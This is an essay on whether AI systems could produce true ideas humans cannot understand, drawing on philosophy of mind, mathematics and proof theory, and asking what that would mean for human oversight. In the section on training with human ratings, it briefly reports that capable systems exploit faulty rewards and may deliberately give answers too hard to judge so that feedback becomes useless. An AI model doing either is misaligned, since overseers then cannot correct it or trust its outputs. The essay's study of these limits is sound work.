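# Whether an AI could present ideas humans cannot comprehend, and what that would mean for oversight

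## What it means to understand an idea, and why overseers need to

An AI system that surpasses people at science or engineering might one day put forward a true idea that no human can understand. Philosophers have long argued over whether such ideas exist. The answer also matters for human oversight of AI, because an overseer (the person or group that judges a system's outputs in order to train it, correct it or decide whether to act on them) usually works by reading those outputs and forming a view of them. David Manheim, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, illustrates the uncertainty by contrasting chess with music. Chess programs beat every human player, yet their games are still recognisably chess, and a strong player who reviews them can mostly see what the program was doing. A superhuman composer might instead write brilliantly structured music that sounds like static to people,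 and listeners could not tell whether it was brilliant or meaningless.

Neither example fits the contrast quite cleanly. In chess, even grandmasters cannot explain some of the moves in endgame tables, which programmers build by having a computer work through every possible position with a handful of pieces left. A table may show a forced win in fifty moves, and the only reason anyone can give for a particular move is that the computer tried all the others. Listeners faced with the static could still test whether a compression program shrinks the recording, or whether a second AI can predict how it continues. Success would show that the recording has structure, but not that the music is good. Manheim himself came to think the music example a poor one, since people can already make puzzles that nobody can solve. He wanted to know whether problems that people care about, such as reversing ageing,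 have solutions that people cannot understand.

### Four things a person can do with a claim

Some of the difficulty lies in the word "understanding". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Understanding* (2021) calls it a protean concept. A person may grasp what a claim says, grasp why it is true, verify it, or use it. In the sense that matters for oversight, understanding a claim means grasping what it says and why it is true, well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and notice when it would fail. Verifying a claim means establishing by a reliable procedure that it is correct, whether or not anybody knows why.

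People often do some of these things without the others. A passenger who overhears that the 8.15 will be late understands the claim but has not yet used or verified it. A traveller who cannot read Japanese shows a Tokyo taxi driver a card with her hotel's address written in Japanese. She uses the address without understanding the words, and verifies it when she sees the hotel.

Aspirin is a less extreme case. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors could see that it dulled pain, but the pharmacologist John Vane only worked out how in 1971. For some seventy years, patients understood the claim "this will help your headache", had good evidence for it and acted on it, though nobody understood why it was true. People can also see why a claim would be true without having verified it. A mechanic who hears that a car won't start, and remembers that its owner leaves the lights on, sees at once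 why the battery would be flat. She may well be right, but she hasn't verified it until she tests the battery with a meter, and a wrong explanation might have felt just as satisfying.

The difference between verifying and understanding is clearest in mathematics. The odd numbers, added up from 1, always total a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. The textbook proof assumes that the first $n$ odd numbers sum to $n^2$, then adds the next one, $2n + 1$, to get $n^2 + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)^2$. A student can check every line of this and still not see what odd numbers have to do with squares. A drawing makes the connection obvious. Wrapping a new row and column around two sides of an $n$-by-$n$ block of dots takes exactly $2n + 1$ dots and makes the next square. According to D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics*, mathematicians themselves distinguish proofs that explain their results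 from proofs that only prove them. The gap between verifying a proof and understanding it can be very large. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a computer-checked proof was correct, though mathematicians had yet to explain its new ideas.

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why, and starts from an answer with roots in Aristotle, that the person gains knowledge of the cause. That answer is incomplete if knowing the cause only means being able to repeat it. A child who has learned to say "the moon got in the way" knows, in a sense, what caused the eclipse of the sun, but she may have no idea whether there could be another one when the moon is full. (There could not, because a full moon is on the far side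 of the earth from the sun.) Some philosophers conclude that one person can pass knowledge to another just by telling her, but cannot pass on understanding in the same way, since the learner has to do the grasping herself. Similarly, an overseer may believe a true explanation that an AI system gives in plain English and still be unable to tell when it stops applying.

### Out of reach for now, or for good

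An idea is out of reach in practice if humans have not yet grasped it but could with more time, better explanation or new concepts. Nuclear fission was out of reach in practice for the best-educated person of the sixteenth century, who would have needed several textbooks and a patient teacher to have a chance of understanding it. An idea is out of reach in principle if no human could grasp it with any amount of time, teaching or aid. Some philosophers hold that certain truths are out of reach in principle because human ways of forming concepts cannot extend to them, a limit known as cognitive closure.

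An engineer who fails to understand a design cannot tell from that failure alone whether the idea behind it is merely difficult or beyond any human. If she has to decide by Friday, the difference may not matter to her, since she has no time to learn an idea that takes ten years of study. But it matters a great deal to what anyone should do next, because paying for teachers and better explanations makes sense only if a human could eventually understand the idea.

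The endgame tables also suggest that some correct answers may have nothing in them to understand. Nobody can explain the billionth digit of pi except by doing the calculation, and a cleverer mind presumably couldn't either. Similarly, some outputs of a powerful search could be correct because every alternative is worse, with no shorter reason for any mind to find. It is hard to be sure of this even for endgames, because a good enough teacher might find patterns in the tables that nobody has yet put into words.

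### What exactly people fail to understand

Sometimes the output itself is unreadable, like the static. Often the output is readable and only the reason for it is unclear. Any beginner can read "rook to e7", but perhaps nobody understands why the move wins. People may also understand both the move and the reason for it without being able to follow the vast number of arithmetical operations inside the program that produced them.

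In current AI systems, that internal process is almost always opaque. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Judge, Nitzberg and Russell's observation that designers do not write the behaviour into the program, and that nobody can yet read it from the system's huge array of tuned numbers. The paper proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about work they have accepted from AI systems, somewhat as in a thesis defence, and halt development of anything the responsible people cannot explain unaided. The researchers would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the implementation behaves. Because the proposal takes the opacity of current systems for granted, they would not be expected to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can.

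That concession seems reasonable. Nobody can read a colleague's neurons either, but colleagues can still check each other's work because they can examine both the work and the reasons for it. An opaque process becomes a much bigger problem when the reasons are obscure too, because the reviewer can then examine only the output and its track record.

### How overseers shape AI systems

Overseers come in while developers are training a system, and again before somebody acts on what it produces. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, set out the usual recipe for training a language model on human ratings. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human raters mark the one they prefer. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as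 the raters would. Finally they adjust the first model so that its answers score well, which in a common form means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r_\theta$ the score from the reward model, $\pi_\phi$ the model in training and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the model after the first stage. The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model in training for straying too far from what that earlier model would have written.

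The raters' preferences affect training only through $r_\theta$. If raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good, then $r_\theta$ measures what looks good, and training pushes the model towards that. Ji and colleagues note that flaws in human feedback matter more on tasks people find hard to evaluate, and they cite evidence that more capable systems exploit a faulty reward more. They also describe a worse case, in which a system deliberately gives answers that people struggle to comprehend and judge, until their feedback is useless.

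Review before action rests on the same assumption. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as people monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. But a reviewer also has to judge how the system will handle other cases. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that to call a system fit for its purpose is to predict that it will perform acceptably in future cases outside the test. He asks what to make of a chess computer that can defeat a world champion and then lose to an amateur. Understanding is most useful for this kind of prediction. Someone who knows why something works has some idea of where it will stop working, whereas a record of past successes is a good guide only to similar cases.

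The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify well how much these people must understand. They think approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. That is probably too strong as a general rule. A doctor who prescribed aspirin in 1950 did not know how it worked, but her approval still meant something because patients had been taking it for decades. Their view is much more plausible for the work they have in mind, in which AI systems write the code and run the experiments that go into the next AI systems. A flaw in that work may be hard to repair once it reaches a trained model, and it may never be discovered.

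They also expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, which means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues remark that a human can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding the result. An engineer might be able to read any single line of such code, but in practice there is too much of it to understand as a whole.

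Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers judge systems more capable than themselves. The definitions that Bodkin and colleagues collect suggest that the emphasis has shifted. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as training a system well with limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A common approach is to give the human an easier question. For example, a person who has not read a long book cannot judge a summary of it, but she can judge a summary of a few pages, and then a summary of several such summaries. Ji and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues that splits up book summarisation in roughly this way. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes something similar for programmers, who would stop reviewing every change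 to a program and instead review the much shorter list of decisions and requirements that machines check the changes against.

Such methods must leave the supervisor something important to judge, and it is far from clear that they always can. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see a "tautological challenge" in relying on humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance. If other AI systems do the monitoring, they are exposed to the same risks as the systems they monitor. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

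### An invented example: the power grid

Suppose a city's electricity company asks an AI system for better values for several thousand grid settings: the thresholds at which relays cut off a line, the hours when batteries charge, and the voltage at each substation. The system returns a complete list and claims that the city will waste less power and have fewer blackouts. The engineers can read every setting. Each is within the permitted range, and some are what they would have chosen themselves. But they cannot say why the settings as a whole would work, or what else they would do, for instance on a hot evening with one line already down. Suppose also that the system is not deceiving anyone, meaning that it is not trying to make the engineers believe something it does not believe itself.

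The engineers understand what each setting in the proposal says and could load it today. They can partly verify it by running the settings in a simulator against last year's weather, but the simulator tests only the conditions someone thought to include. They do not understand why the proposal would work, so they are poorly equipped to notice when it would fail. If they ask the system for its reasons, they may get a clear paragraph and still understand the design no better than the child understood the eclipse. They do not know whether they could understand it after a month of study, only after someone developed a new branch of electrical engineering, or never.

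The grid's purpose won't require its design to be readable, either. Residents can use electricity without knowing any relay settings, but they have to find their way around a city. Manheim thought that an AI planning a city would have to keep it legible, because a city its residents couldn't understand would be a bad city.

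## Whether some ideas are closed to human minds in principle

The engineers might come to understand their grid if they studied it for long enough. Several philosophers think that no human could understand certain other truths, even with unlimited study and any teacher. The best-known version of this view comes from Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He defines a mind of type M as cognitively closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P", and to a theory T exactly when those procedures cannot extend to an understanding of T.

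An idea can be closed to one kind of mind and open to another. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot. Presumably no monkey can form the concept of an electron, but electrons still exist. A closed idea can also be simple. McGinn thinks that a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and that no human can conceive what a bat experiences when it navigates by echo, though he counts both experiences as simple.

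McGinn credits the general picture to two earlier writers. The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if it takes centuries, and mysteries, which have natural answers that human minds have no way of reaching. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further, arguing that every finite mind has built-in structure that restricts what it can think, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted in Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*). Fodor's argument doesn't depend on evolution, so it would apply equally to a Martian or an AI system.

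### Why McGinn thinks consciousness is closed to us

McGinn wanted to explain why philosophers have made so little progress on how a brain produces conscious experience. He thinks that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, accounts for consciousness, and that some true scientific theory describes it. But he also thinks that humans have only two ways to try to identify P, and that neither can work.

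One way to look for P, the property of the brain that would explain consciousness, is to look inward. A person who does this finds her experiences, but not how they depend on her brain. The other way is to study the brain, where a scientist finds things laid out in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain why anyone feels anything. Scientists do often form concepts of things they can't see. McGinn suggests that they arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller objects of the same general kind as the ones around them. But he thinks people introduce such concepts only to explain what they have observed. Nobody observes consciousness by looking at a brain, so in his view nobody will ever need P to explain those observations, and nobody will arrive at it that way.

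It is hard to know how strong McGinn's argument is, because several of its steps rest on what he finds he can imagine. He admits that the long history of failure to solve the mind-body problem is suggestive but hardly conclusive. If he is right, though, even descendants with far larger frontal lobes would get no further as long as they still built their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that solved the problem would have to think about brains and experiences roughly as we think about numbers, without starting from anything it had perceived or felt.

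McGinn leaves open whether the closure is absolute, meaning that no possible mind could solve the problem, or only relative, meaning that some other kind of mind could. An AI system could present people with a closed idea only if the closure were relative.

### The argument from other animals

Many people who doubt McGinn about consciousness still find it natural to suppose that something or other must be beyond us, because so much is beyond other animals. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

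1. Other animals cannot form some of the concepts that humans have. No dog will ever understand prime numbers or the rules of chess.
2. Human minds are also products of evolution, with a particular structure.
3. So there are probably some truths that humans cannot grasp.
4. A mind with a different structure might be able to grasp them.

Chomsky thinks it should be obvious to anyone who accepts modern biology that human understanding has limits. He has also argued that people should be glad of these limits, because a mind with no built-in structure could not begin any inquiry. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an evolutionary reason to expect such limits, which is that our ancestors did not have to understand the universe to leave offspring, and natural selection rarely produces abilities that nobody needs.

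The first premise is surely true, but it may not tell us much about our own case. Dogs lack the concept of a prime number, but they also lack language, writing and schools. Perhaps a few missing abilities explain everything they cannot learn, and perhaps humans have those abilities. Boudry and colleagues illustrate this by comparing an adding machine, which can only add, with a computer, which descends from adding machines but can run any program and fails only at tasks that demand infinite resources. Animals could be closed to many things in the way an adding machine is, while human thought extends indefinitely. They offer this only as a possibility, but it is enough to show that the third step does not follow automatically from the first two.

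The second premise has a similar weakness, since a computer also has a very particular structure. Vlerick (2017) complains in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* that it is still unclear exactly how our genes constrain our scientific theories, and that this often leads people to conclude without warrant that parts of the world are closed to us.

Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors notice that humans have never travelled near the speed of light or lived close to a very massive object, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since, yet physicists now teach curved space-time to students. This is a good answer to Pinker, because it shows that brains that evolved for other purposes can understand general relativity. It is a weaker answer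 to the claim that some ideas are closed to us, because the history of science can only include ideas that people managed to have.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel offers a closer comparison than dogs. He imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk, ask questions and learn a good deal, but there are truths they will never understand, including much of mathematics. He then imagines beings who are to us as we are to these people. It seems quite possible that such beings could conceive of things that we never could. The objection that dogs have no language doesn't apply to this comparison, because the people in it can talk.

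### Whether anything could count as a thought we cannot translate

Donald Davidson raised a different doubt in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Suppose a linguist meets creatures that make elaborate noises, and she wants to know whether they are speaking. Her evidence would be that she can work out what some of the noises mean, for example that the creatures make one when it starts to rain and another when they are hungry. If she could not translate any of them, it is hard to see what evidence could show that the noises were a language rather than mere sound, like that of a waterfall. Listeners to the superhuman music that sounds like static would have much the same difficulty. Davidson also thought that we cannot make sense of a sentence being true apart from translating it into a language we know. He concluded that any truth that can be stated in another language can also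 be stated in ours.

Nagel replies that Davidson lets the limits of our thought determine what exists. He thinks that very general ideas, such as existence and truth, can apply to things we could not describe in any detail. He imagines that one of the people with a mental age of nine takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are truths that he and everyone like him could never understand. There would be such truths, and it would be odd for Davidson to tell him that his question made no sense.

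Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this reply incomplete because Nagel explains why it is natural to reject Davidson's conclusion but not what is wrong with the reasons that led Davidson to it. That criticism seems fair. But Davidson's question about evidence is most troubling when translation fails completely, which probably wouldn't happen with an AI system. If a system wrote clearly about relays and batteries, and its designs worked, people would have some reason to think that a passage nobody could follow also meant something. Davidson argued separately that when translation fails only partly, nobody can say for certain whether the other speaker has different concepts or merely different beliefs. Even if he is right, an overseer still could not follow the passage.

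Edward's own example shows that Davidson could be right about translation without this helping us very much. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign, and asks why. The players tell her that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how, and show her on the board, and she still doesn't follow. They test her and find that she can understand such explanations only when the position is fairly simple, and that this will never change. She has every concept the explanation uses: king, move, checkmate. So even if people could state every truth in their own language, some of those statements might be beyond them. (If all she lacks is the memory to keep track of several positions at once, her difficulty is probably more like the practical limits of time and memory than the kind of closure McGinn had in mind.)

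### Finding an idea intuitive and being able to work with it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understanding". Humans are representationally closed to some part of the world if they can never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. People can intuitively grasp a false theory, as followers of Ptolemy did when they believed that the sun went round the earth. They can also have a true theory that never feels intuitive. Quantum mechanics may be an example, if it is broadly correct. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but no one finds it natural that a particle could be in two places at once.

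Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's evidence bears only on intuition. In a 1993 book, McGinn describes how the head spins when people think about minds and brains, and infers that the true theory is out of reach. But plenty of theories that made people's heads spin turned out to be true. This is a good objection to his appeal to bafflement, but a less complete one to his argument about how people form concepts, which would need an answer even if nobody felt baffled.

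Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues observe that a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert can often sense that an answer is wrong before calculating the right one. The expert can also explain the theory, apply it to new cases and say where it breaks down. These abilities are enough for the kind of understanding an overseer needs, even if the expert never pictures what the theory describes.

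A true theory may not be enough for oversight, however. Suppose an AI system gave physicists a correct set of equations that ran to thousands of pages, and that nobody could apply or explain without going back to the system. Humans would have an accurate representation of that part of the world, but an overseer deciding what to do with it would be no better off. Boudry and colleagues allow that science may progress beyond human comprehension. Their optimism about what humans can represent is compatible with pessimism about what overseers will understand.

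Their other main argument is that McGinn and his allies focus too much on a single, unaided brain. People cannot see X-rays, but they can see the images X-rays leave on film. Nobody can work out the climate's behaviour in her head, but climate scientists use mathematics and computers to do much of the work. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was found, but physicists collectively do. Metaphors can also build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Newton had earlier explained how planets orbit by imagining a cannonball shot from a mountaintop. If human inquiry does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect each step to take more effort than the last, without any step becoming impossible.

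Since people can combine such aids without any obvious limit, Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a question permanently closed must show that no combination would help, including aids that nobody has invented yet. That demand is reasonable for McGinn, who names a specific question, but less reasonable for someone who says only that there is probably some truth humans cannot grasp. Anyone who claimed that humans could grasp everything would have just as much to prove. Vlerick and Boudry explicitly do not claim this, and say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails.

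### From ants to humans to machines

Discussions of superintelligent AI often use a version of the animal argument in which humans take the place of the animals. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* tells stories about humans who devote their lives to serving ants. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them next to the ants and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood an explanation afterwards, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. In another story, a fungus wipes out many of the colonies, and the humans, who may only give the ants information, cannot explain infectious disease to them.

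Conitzer says he needs the analogy with ants because no human can give a direct example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of. He also admits the analogy fails in some ways. For instance, humans and ants both evolved, whereas an AI system would be something quite different that people had made.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against the single scale of intelligence that the comparison with ants suggests, on which a future AI would rank above humans as humans rank above ants. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, any single score would be arbitrary. AI systems combine superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel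 expect this to continue. A system could therefore greatly outperform humans on many tests without being to us as we are to ants, and its scores would not show that it had any concept we could not form.

This weakens the step from "humans understand things that ants cannot" to "a more capable AI will understand things that humans cannot". But the fourth step of the animal argument only requires a mind different from ours, not a more capable one. McGinn didn't rely on ranking minds either. He says that minds, like bodies, come in different shapes and sizes and suit different tasks. One might expect a very unfamiliar mind to be a better source of ideas we cannot have than a faster version of ours.

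Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is doing. They don't say the failure would be permanent. They also call AI the strangest intelligence humans have met so far, stranger than an octopus. That may be true of its workings, but today's language models learned mostly from human writing, so they have very likely picked up many of our concepts.

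### Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could understand.

Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which could carry out any calculation that any other machine of its general type could, given the right program and enough memory. Deutsch himself argued in 1985 that a universal computer of a suitable kind could simulate any finite physical system. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow a program one step at a time, so she can in principle carry out the same calculations as a computer. That includes any calculation an AI system can do, because an AI system is a program running on a computer. The AI may be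 much faster and have far more memory, but she can use machines to make up the difference.

The other part of Deutsch's case is that people come to understand the world by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that they could apply this method to any subject. In his view, to say that another being could understand something that humans never could, even with machines to help them, is to say that the world isn't explicable, and he regards that as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

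An obvious objection is that someone can carry out every step of a calculation without understanding what it is about. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers does roughly two hundred billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or piece of a word. Suppose a clerk did them by hand, one a second. After more than six thousand years she would have one word or piece of a word, but she would not know why the calculation produced it, or even that the calculation had anything to do with electricity grids. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them. Some of Searle's critics replied that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Perhaps they do, but an overseer in the man's position would still lack that understanding.

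Deutsch could reply that he never said the clerk would understand. If understanding an idea means running the right program, her brain could run that program directly, and she would not have to copy out the steps of someone else's. But a brain that can run a program may have no way to acquire it. A phone can run a chess program, but nobody can install one by reading it the rules of chess. People get new ideas by talking, reading, practising and thinking. McGinn's definition concerns whether those methods can lead to every idea, and he says we cannot simply stipulate that they can. A surgeon might one day rewire a person's brain so that it could run the program. But if that person's mental powers became dramatically greater than ours, they would no longer count as one of us on Edward's reading of Nagel, and the idea would still be closed to everybody else.

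Nagel's people with a mental age of nine are also awkward for Deutsch. They can follow simple written rules, so given enough paper they could carry out any calculation too. Either they could eventually understand general relativity, which is hard to believe, or the ability to carry out any calculation does not guarantee the ability to understand every idea. Deutsch might accept the first option and say that only a lack of memory, time, interest or good explanations could hold them back for good. Because these people are imaginary, it is unclear how anyone could prove him wrong. But his argument would then rest mostly on his view about explanation, with little support from the theory of computation.

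### Whether anyone could recognise a closed idea

Neither Davidson nor Deutsch rules out ideas that are closed to humans, and such ideas seem at least possible. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel thinks McGinn's version is impossible for another reason. He argues, roughly, that understanding a problem includes understanding what would count as a solution, so people could not understand a problem whose solution was closed to them. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against him.

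McGinn's own paper describes a case that seems to count against Kriegel's argument. A creature that could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived might see water freeze and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. Knowing what would count as a solution may also involve very little understanding. The electricity company knows that a solution to its problem would mean fewer blackouts, and it could recognise one by that test without understanding how it worked. Even if Kriegel is right, his argument covers only problems that humans can understand, not answers to questions that no human could ask.

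It is much harder to say how likely closure is. The animal argument gives some reason to expect it and the record of science gives some reason not to, but neither comes close to settling the matter. There are so many truths that it would be a little surprising if humans could grasp all of them. Even so, when people fail to understand something an AI system has told them, there will usually be a more ordinary explanation than closure, such as the idea being difficult, new or badly explained.

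Even if an idea were closed to human minds, we might be unable to tell. Boudry and colleagues point out that to be sure consciousness is closed to us, McGinn would have to know about the nature of consciousness, the makeup of the human mind, and why the two do not match, which is more than he could know under his own theory. They also quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that anyone who poses a question to call it unanswerable has already started people working on an answer.

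A mind that did grasp the idea would be better able to judge, as the chess players were when they tested the child. An AI system could try to teach people in every way it knew and report that none had worked. People would see the failures for themselves, and if the system's predictions kept coming true, they would have reason to think there was something to learn. But they couldn't tell whether another teacher, or a notation not yet invented, would do better. If the alien anthropologists had tried to teach general relativity to the humans they met 40,000 years ago, all their pupils would presumably have failed, even though people have since learned it.

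## Ideas that are out of reach only in practice

An idea can be beyond everyone alive, as general relativity once was, and still be possible for humans to understand. It may be too long, have too many parts to hold in mind at once, or depend on a concept that nobody has thought of yet. These obstacles call for different remedies and are easy to confuse.

A proof can be out of reach only because of its length. Suppose a computer-checked proof ran to 17 million lines. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day with no days off, would need about sixteen years to read it once. She would probably not finish, even if no single line gave her trouble.

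DragonGod, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, thinks that the only concepts no human can fully grasp are ones too large for working memory, and that people can get round this limit with pen and paper or a computer. This conclusion is close to Deutsch's. One reader replied that nobody can predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, even with the best software short of AI. That seems to me a fair objection, at least to the pen and paper. The shape depends on how hundreds of amino acids push and pull on one another at once, and writing down the sequence doesn't show anyone the result. A school timetable is a simpler example. It fits on one sheet of paper, but hardly anyone can say why it works, because moving one lesson can take a room or a teacher from another.

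A missing concept can make even a very short statement unintelligible. A Roman engineer, however clever, would not have understood the five words "the current lags the voltage".

A missing concept can also look like a shortage of memory. Most people could not memorise 149162536496481100121 at a glance, since it has twenty-one digits and short-term memory holds about seven items. But anyone who notices that the digits are the squares of 1 to 11 written in order can remember them easily, and even continue the series, without any increase in memory capacity.

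### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos found a much more extreme example, in which the apparent obstacle is length. In *A curious inference* (1987) he gave an argument with five premises:

1. $f(n, 1) = s(1)$, for every $n$.
2. $f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))$, for every $x$.
3. $f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))$, for every $n$ and $x$.
4. $D(1)$.
5. If $D(x)$, then $D(s(x))$, for every $x$.

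The conclusion is

$$D\big(f(s(s(s(s(1)))),\; s(s(s(s(1)))))\big)$$

We can read $s(x)$ as the number after $x$, and $D$ as some property, such as being blue. The conclusion is then that $f(5, 5)$ is blue. The fourth and fifth premises are that 1 is blue and that the number after any blue number is blue. So every number is blue, including $f(5, 5)$, whatever number that is. Most people can see this almost at once.

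The first three premises make $f$ grow very fast. $f(1, x)$ is $2x$, $f(2, x)$ is $2^x$, and $f(3, x)$ is a stack of $x$ 2s, each the exponent of the one below. A stack of only five 2s is a number with nearly 20,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. $f(4, 4)$ is a stack of 65,536 2s, and $f(5, 5)$ is vastly larger.

The argument is hard to write out in first-order logic, the standard system in logic textbooks. First-order logic lets us talk about all objects, but not about all properties or all sets of objects. A person confined to it cannot say "every number that one can reach by counting up from 1". *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) describes roughly what she would have to do instead. She would show that 1 is blue, so 2 is blue, so 3 is blue, using the fifth premise each time, until she reached $f(5, 5)$.

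Boolos proved that every derivation of the conclusion in the standard textbook system he chose contains at least $f(4, 4)$ symbols, so that system offers no short cut. He added that no "actual or conceivable creature or device" could ever write one down, a description that covers any AI system, however large.

### The same conclusion in a page

The short proof uses one more concept. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and if, whenever it contains some $x$, it also contains $s(x)$. Let $N$ be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. In Ketland's version the proof then goes more or less as follows:

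1. $N$ is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Any other inductive set contains everything in $N$.
2. By the fourth and fifth premises, the blue things form an inductive set. So everything in $N$ is blue.
3. Call $n$ tame if $f(n, x)$ is in $N$ for every $x$ in $N$. To see that 1 is tame, consider the set of all $x$ for which $f(1, x)$ is in $N$. It contains 1, because $f(1, 1) = s(1)$. If it contains $x$ it also contains $s(x)$, because $f(1, s(x))$ is only two steps on from $f(1, x)$. So the set is inductive and includes all of $N$.
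4. If $n$ is tame, then so is $s(n)$. Consider the set of all $x$ for which $f(s(n), x)$ is in $N$. Again it contains 1. If it contains $x$, then $f(s(n), s(x))$ equals $f(n, f(s(n), x))$, which is $f$ applied to $n$ and something in $N$. Since $n$ is tame, the result is in $N$. So this set is inductive too.
5. The tame things therefore form an inductive set, which means that everything in $N$ is tame. In particular 5 is tame, so $f(5, 5)$ is in $N$, and so it is blue.

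Boolos's own proof does not require anyone to work out $f(5, 5)$. It fills less than a page, according to *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005). Someone who had seen only the first-order problem might have asked for more time or a faster computer, but neither would have helped. They lacked a concept, and the apparent limit of size disappeared once somebody supplied it.

Using the concept does require reasoning about all sets of things, and assuming that for any condition one can state, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) point out in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that extra first-order lemmas would not have been enough, because the lemma one needs is about properties in general. Most people reason this way without noticing. Boolos thought that first-order logic is a poor model of how people recognise what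 follows from what, because we so easily recognise his inference as valid.

Using the right concept is much easier than thinking of it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to several automatic theorem provers that can reason about properties. None could solve it unaided. The researchers then added two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "$f(x, y)$ belongs to every inductive set". With these, three provers found short proofs in between 14 seconds and about four minutes, and came up with the necessary lemmas themselves. When the researchers combined the definitions into one, a prover called E needed a fraction of a second.

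According to the 2026 paper, such provers still do not generally introduce the definition without help. They are specialised search programs. A language model would presumably do better, but only because it could have read Boolos, so this problem is a poor test of whether an AI system can invent a concept.

### How much a stronger system can save

Boolos's inference is one of a family. As Benzmüller and Kerber note in *A Lost Proof* (2001), one can make the first-order proof longer than any limit one cares to name, while the short proof still takes about a page. Kurt Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. He considered a series of systems for arithmetic. The first is about numbers, the next is also about sets of numbers, the next about sets of those sets, and so on. Take any system in the series, and any computable function $g$, however fast it grows. Then there are infinitely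 many statements that both this system and the next can prove, but for which

$$k > g(\ell)$$

where $k$ is the length of the shortest proof in the weaker system and $\ell$ the length of the shortest proof in the stronger one. If $g(\ell)$ is $2^\ell$, a proof of 100 lines in the stronger system may correspond to one of more than $2^{100}$ lines in the weaker. Boolos's own $f$ would serve as $g$ too.

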